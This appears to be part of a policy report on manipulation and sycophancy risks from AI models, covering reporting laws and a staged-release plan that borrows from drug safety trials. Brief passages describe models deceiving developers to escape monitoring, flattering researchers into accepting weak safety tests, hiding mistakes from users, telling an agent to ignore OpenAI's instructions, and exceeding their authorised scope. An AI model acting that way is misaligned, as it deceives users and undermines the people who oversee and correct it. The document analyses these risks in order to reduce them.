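Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's framework no longer included persuasion even as a research category. In Fortune (2025), an unnamed safety researcher defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment and less clear-cut than the risk of biological weapons. The experiments at Google DeepMind have since shown that a developer can measure at least short-term persuasion before release, though the researcher described the difficulty fairly. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to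 its framework five months after OpenAI's change.

Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation, although it does for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It argues that monitoring after deployment may suit manipulation risks better than evaluations beforehand. For a model that never reaches the public, that monitoring would have to happen inside the company, but the framework covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model approached its critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the treatment of persuasion could change again.

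### Duties to report harm

The main laws on advanced AI are designed for disasters. OpenAI's governance framework counts more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident as severe harm, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar threshold. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in separate conversations over a year, these would probably count as 60 incidents, and none would reach the threshold.

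California's act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more clearly than the other laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a model flattered a researcher into accepting a weak safety test, that would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the flattery was part of an attempt to escape control.

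The European Union's AI Act is better suited to individual harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which can include the death of one person or serious damage to one person's health. A provider could have to report a suicide to which its chatbot contributed, if it learned of the death and recognised the connection. But the duty mainly concerns models on the European market, and the act's recitals exclude some purely internal uses, so it might not cover a model that an American company kept for its own researchers.

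New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. New York and California already require companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, California will also require these companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. A count of referrals doesn't show how many people a chatbot harmed. Neither state's companion chatbot law would normally apply to a research assistant used only by staff.

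None of these laws requires developers to report ordinary flattery. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system in September 2026 that could fill part of the gap, because it also covers unreleased models. Any employee can report behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or instructions, which include the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones.

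An employee would first have to recognise the flattery, and OpenAI would then have to decide that the case was worth publishing. The first six reports described models that hid their mistakes from users and one that told an agent to ignore OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI cautions that the reports cover individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

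## How could access be widened with little harm and good detection?

A developer can widen access to a new model in stages, moving to the next stage only if the evidence from the last one supports it. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, and drug regulators have worked this way for decades.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), came out in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

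OpenAI used the time to gather evidence. Four outside research groups studied the model, including one at Cornell University that examined how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models. OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. They cautioned that state agencies and other skilled groups would have been hard to observe.

Each step of GPT-2's release gave everyone a more capable model, whereas the steps considered here give the same model to more people. GPT-2's users ran it on their own computers, so OpenAI had no conversations to study and could not withdraw a version once it was out. OpenAI's evidence therefore concerned misuse, and would hardly have shown whether the model flattered its own users. OpenAI didn't fully control the timetable, since a group of students published a similar model before the staged release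 ended.

### A vaccine that passed its trials

Drug trials are too small to find rare side effects, so surveillance continues after a medicine is approved. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, examined 161 standard medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Companies had tested the median medicine on 1,708 people. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still affect 1 person in 570. Surveillance can be slow to find harms. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, among medicines launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch was four years to the first reported reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal.

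RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, was a much faster case. US regulators licensed it in August 1998. In trials of RotaShield and related vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Chance could easily explain that difference.

By June 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report by the US public health agency CDC, describes 15 cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, that doctors and others had reported by early July. Eleven infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than the 14 to 16 expected by chance. But CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and two small, inconclusive studies suggested a higher risk. It recommended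 postponing vaccination before anyone had established that the vaccine caused the illness.

Larger investigations then found that RotaShield caused intussusception, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials had a 25 to 50 percent chance of containing no extra cases, because only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before licensing. The 1.5 million doses went to at least 500,000 infants, which implies at least 50 to 100 extra cases.

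The next rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, was tested in a trial designed to find this side effect before release. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the plan to enrol at least 60,000 infants and add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000, until the evidence was good enough. The trial ended with about 70,000 infants, whereas a fixed-size trial would have needed about 85,000. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after a dose and then every six weeks for up to a year. An independent board learned whether each sick infant had received the vaccine or a placebo, and could recommend stopping the trial after any case. In simulations, this design had at least an 85 percent chance of stopping a vaccine as risky as RotaShield, and a 6 percent chance of stopping a safe one.

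A well-designed trial can therefore find some harms before the public does. But RotaTeq's researchers knew what to look for because RotaShield had already harmed infants in general use. Regulators still asked for studies after licensing, because infants vaccinated routinely may differ from those in trials.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A vaccine stays the same after approval, while OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each update could make earlier evidence outdated.

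Harm from a chatbot is also harder to attribute than harm from a vaccine. Intussusception shows up on an X-ray, has a known background rate, and followed RotaShield within about two weeks. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a chatbot made someone trust their friends less. Duijnhoven and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary reports can reveal rare reactions to medicines, but not common illnesses that take a long time to develop.

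Chatbot users also have nobody with the responsibilities of a prescribing doctor, who can refuse a medicine to a patient at particular risk, watch for side effects and report them.

In some ways a developer has the easier task, because it can record every exposure, assign versions at random at little cost, and withdraw a hosted model from everyone within a day.

### Repeated looks and false alarms

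A developer that widens access in steps will want to check the results every day, so that it can stop quickly. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. Suppose the new model is exactly as safe as the current one, and the developer stops if a test finds a difference at the usual 5 percent level. Checking once gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Checking ten times, at equal intervals as the sample grows, raises the chance to about 19 percent, and checking 50 times raises it to about 32 percent, because random variation can produce a significant result at any check. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the chance approaches 100 percent if the sample can grow without limit.

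A sequential test uses a stricter threshold that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. In one simple version, the developer randomly assigns half the participants to the new model and half to the current one, and counts confirmed harmful conversations, at most one per person. A score starts at 1. The developer multiplies it by 1.8 for each case from the new model and by 0.2 for each case from the current one, and stops the release if the score reaches 20.

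If the two models are equally safe, the next case is equally likely to come from either group. The average multiplier is then (1.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never falls below zero, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 and causing a false alarm. If the new model is much worse, most cases come from its group and the score rises quickly. Six cases from its group and none from the other are enough to stop the release, as are eight and one.

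These multipliers suit failures that the current model almost never shows. If the new model only doubles an existing failure rate, the score tends to fall. Gentler multipliers of 4/3 and 2/3 would detect a doubling, but only after more than 50 cases on average. Watching for many kinds of failure also takes more evidence. With 20 separate scores, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 400 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. Stopping would then take 11 cases from the new model with none from the current one.

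*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which nothing had any effect and checked each one after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a sequential test kept them below 5 percent. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix uses sequential tests when it gives new software to a small group, stopping automatically if performance gets worse. Crashes are much easier to count than flattery, so an AI developer would first need a grader that recognises the harm.

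RotaTeq's researchers did not correct for checking the data repeatedly, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed danger. Their rule was to stop the trial at about six cases in the vaccine group to none in the placebo group, or eight to one. So few infants fell ill that the chance of stopping the trial of a safe vaccine stayed at 6 percent.

### A release plan in four steps

The numbers in the following plan are invented, but a developer could replace them with its own. Suppose the developer wants to catch any serious new failure that occurs in at least 1 in 100,000 conversations, and will accept about 100 harmful conversations before everyone is back on the current model. A grader and human reviewers catch half of all harmful conversations, and the developer needs three days to confirm the problem and withdraw the new model.

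The stopping rule requires six detected cases if none come from the current model. At 50 percent sensitivity, that means 12 harmful conversations on average, whatever the size of the step. That leaves about 90 harmful conversations for the three-day response, or 30 a day. The daily number of conversations with the new model can therefore be at most 30 divided by the highest failure rate still consistent with the evidence.

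Each step must be long enough to collect six cases. To be 95 percent sure of finding that many, the developer needs enough conversations to contain 21 harmful ones on average, which is 21/p conversations for a failure rate p. Staff would presumably already have noticed a failure that occurs in more than 1 in 10 conversations.

| Step | Highest failure rate still possible | Conversations a day with the new model | Conversations in a week | Failure rate the week can rule out |
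|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 2,100 | above 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 21,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 210,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 2.1 million | above 1 in 100,000 |

Each step is ten times as large as the last. After the fourth step, the developer can allow 3 million conversations a day within the same limit on harm. If the developer went straight to 100 million, a failure just too rare for the plan to catch could cause 3,000 harmful conversations while the developer responded.

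A week per step is optimistic, because conversations with the same person resemble one another. If each user has ten moderately similar conversations a week, the developer needs about twice as many conversations. It could run each step for two weeks and bring in new users for the second week, for a total of eight weeks.

The plan depends heavily on close monitoring. If the developer relied on complaints instead, and users reported 1 percent of harmful conversations, it would take 600 harmful conversations to produce six reports. That is six times the limit before the response begins, and smaller steps would not help. Close monitoring is feasible at this scale. In the fourth step, the two groups together have 600,000 conversations a day. A grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would raise about 6,000 false alarms a day, which 13 people could read in a working day at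 a minute per alarm.

A deployment simulation like OpenAI's should come before the first step. It involves no users and can detect failures as rare as those in the fourth step, provided they are visible in a single reply. The live steps are most useful for finding failures that simulation misses, such as a model gradually drawing someone into a false belief.

### Vulnerable volunteers, delayed access and a tested rollback

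At ten conversations per user, the fourth step involves 210,000 users of the new model. If 1 person in 10,000 is prone to delusions that the model would confirm, that step would include about 21 such people, and the first two steps would probably include none.

The developer should therefore run a small parallel group of volunteers at higher risk, with clinical support and prompt review of their conversations. A lower stopping threshold also makes sense for them, because stopping a small trial unnecessarily does much less damage than continuing a harmful one. At a threshold of 5, three cases to none would end the trial, and the chance of a false alarm would be at most 20 percent.

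The stopping rule compares people who get the new model with people assigned to keep the current one. The same comparison can reveal slow harms. The developer could ask 6,400 people in each group about their friendships and wellbeing at the start, after three months and after six months. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a very small average difference between them. Only the people assigned to keep the current model would have to wait six months for the new one.

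If everyone else gets the model after eight weeks, a harm that develops slowly can reach the public about four months before the final survey. Holding back the whole release would prevent that, but it would withhold a model that may well be better than the current one. For an ordinary assistant, an early release with a waiting group seems a reasonable compromise. For a product designed to form attachments, waiting is much easier to justify.

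Outsiders should have a say in who takes part. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends audits during a staged release and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access. That would bring in a wider range of uses and give auditors less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results. The board could also apply the stopping rule, as RotaTeq's independent board did, so that staff hoping for a launch would not decide whether six cases count. The board would need to be free to publish bad news. Apollo Research has some of this freedom in its work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

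The developer should rehearse withdrawing the model before the first step in widening access. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new problems. Cutting the plan's response time from three days to one would lower the expected harm from about 100 conversations to about 40. OpenAI has since built a much faster system, Control Room, which can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That helps contain an AI agent, but a chatbot's users also need a replacement model. The developer should test the replacement too, since the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself sycophantic.

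### Restricting features instead of people

A developer can also let everyone use a model but withhold the features most likely to cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 10 million conversations a day with the model, 1 percent of them with a companion persona, a character that acts as a friend or partner. The model does harm in 1 in 1,000 persona conversations and 1 in 100,000 others.

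| Policy | Harmful conversations a day | Persona conversations left to study | Other conversations left to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 199 | 100,000 | 9.9 million |
| Admit a random half of users | about 100 | 50,000 | 4.95 million |
| Withhold personas from everyone | 99 | none | 9.9 million |
| Allow personas to a random 1 percent of their users | 100 | 1,000 | 9.9 million |

Excluding half the users prevents about as much harm as withholding personas, but it blocks 5 million conversations a day instead of 100,000. Withholding personas therefore prevents about 50 times as much harm per conversation lost. However, those 100,000 conversations contain all the evidence about personas, so without them the developer couldn't learn whether a later version was safe. The last policy prevents almost as much harm and still leaves the developer about one harmful persona conversation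 a day to learn from.

The advantage shrinks if people bring the same problems to the ordinary chatbot. If half the harm in persona conversations comes from users' loneliness and would occur without the persona, withholding the persona prevents 50 harmful conversations a day instead of 100. The developer could measure this by offering the persona to a random group of users and comparing the rate of harmful conversations in that group, including conversations without the persona, to the rate among users who weren't offered it.

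Memory is a good candidate for such an experiment because OpenAI found only that it sometimes worsened sycophancy. Withholding memory from everyone might prevent little harm and could cause some if a safeguard depends on information from earlier conversations, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. Randomly turning memory off for some users would measure its effect without reducing the number of people who use the model.

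Excluding minors restricts who can use the model, but it does so by a characteristic that is relevant to the risk. If the age check works, exclusion prevents all direct harm to minors and loses no evidence about adults. It loses nearly all the evidence about minors, which adult volunteers can't provide. That loss is acceptable while minors remain excluded, but good results with adults don't justify admitting minors later. Age checks also sometimes fail, so the data will include some minors recorded as adults.

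A developer could instead limit a model to certain kinds of work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one option under consideration, offering advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical products without releasing their full capabilities to the public. This would prevent most harm from personal conversations but also remove most of the evidence about them. It suits a company that never intends to offer the model as a general chatbot, but for any other company it postpones personal conversations until after the period of close study.

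### Steps that developers took in 2026

OpenAI's current process resembles the plan in outline. OpenAI separates research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not stay within its authorised scope or describe its own work to users as well as the company wanted. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to let evidence about behaviour stop a release, and here it did so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later.

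Other releases were also gradual or delayed. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic introduced the wait to slow AI's role in building its successors, but such a wait could also give a company time to check whether a model flatters researchers before they rely on it.

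These arrangements widen access in steps, but no developer appears to have published a rate of manipulation that would stop an expansion, or to have assigned early access at random and followed the users for months. Customers whom a government approves one by one are also unlikely to resemble the public.

### Competition, changing users and leaked weights

Competition may lead developers to shorten the steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". A developer that cut the fourth step from a week to a day would see 300,000 conversations, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 14,000. If it then allowed 3 million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would cause about 630 harmful conversations during the three days it took to respond, compared with 90 under the full plan.

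Common rules would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that pausing its strongest models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards when a model crosses a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce them. It also concerns the dangers of superintelligence, so a common minimum standard for manipulation testing would need a separate agreement.

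Competition is a less convincing excuse for omitting the parts of the plan that add little delay or expense. Random assignment, a written stopping rule and a rehearsed rollback hardly delay a release, and a company with hundreds of millions of users loses almost no sales by keeping 6,400 people in a waiting group.

A second objection is that the failure rate may change as access widens. Early volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and people write differently to a model once they have learned what it can do. OpenAI lists such shifts as a limit on its simulations, and they affect live trials too. A clean record in the third step is weak evidence about the fourth if the fourth admits a different kind of user. The developer can reduce this problem by drawing each group at random from the people it intends to admit next, but it can't sample habits that nobody has formed yet, so it has to keep monitoring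 after the last step.

Frequent updates make this harder. GPT-4o's major updates came about every ten weeks on average, and eight weeks of testing would take up most of that interval. A developer could use the full plan only for new models and large changes in training, and test minor updates with a simulation and one short live step. That would be risky if the developer mistook a major update for a minor one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it expected a fairly subtle change.

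The plan also can't be applied to a model whose weights, the files that contain the trained model, are public. Anyone who has the weights can run the model independently, and the developer can't roll back those copies or see their conversations. Even a hosted trial carries this risk if security is poor. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer that intends to publish weights should first complete all the steps with a hosted version, including the months of follow-up, because it can't reverse the release if a harm that develops slowly appears afterwards.
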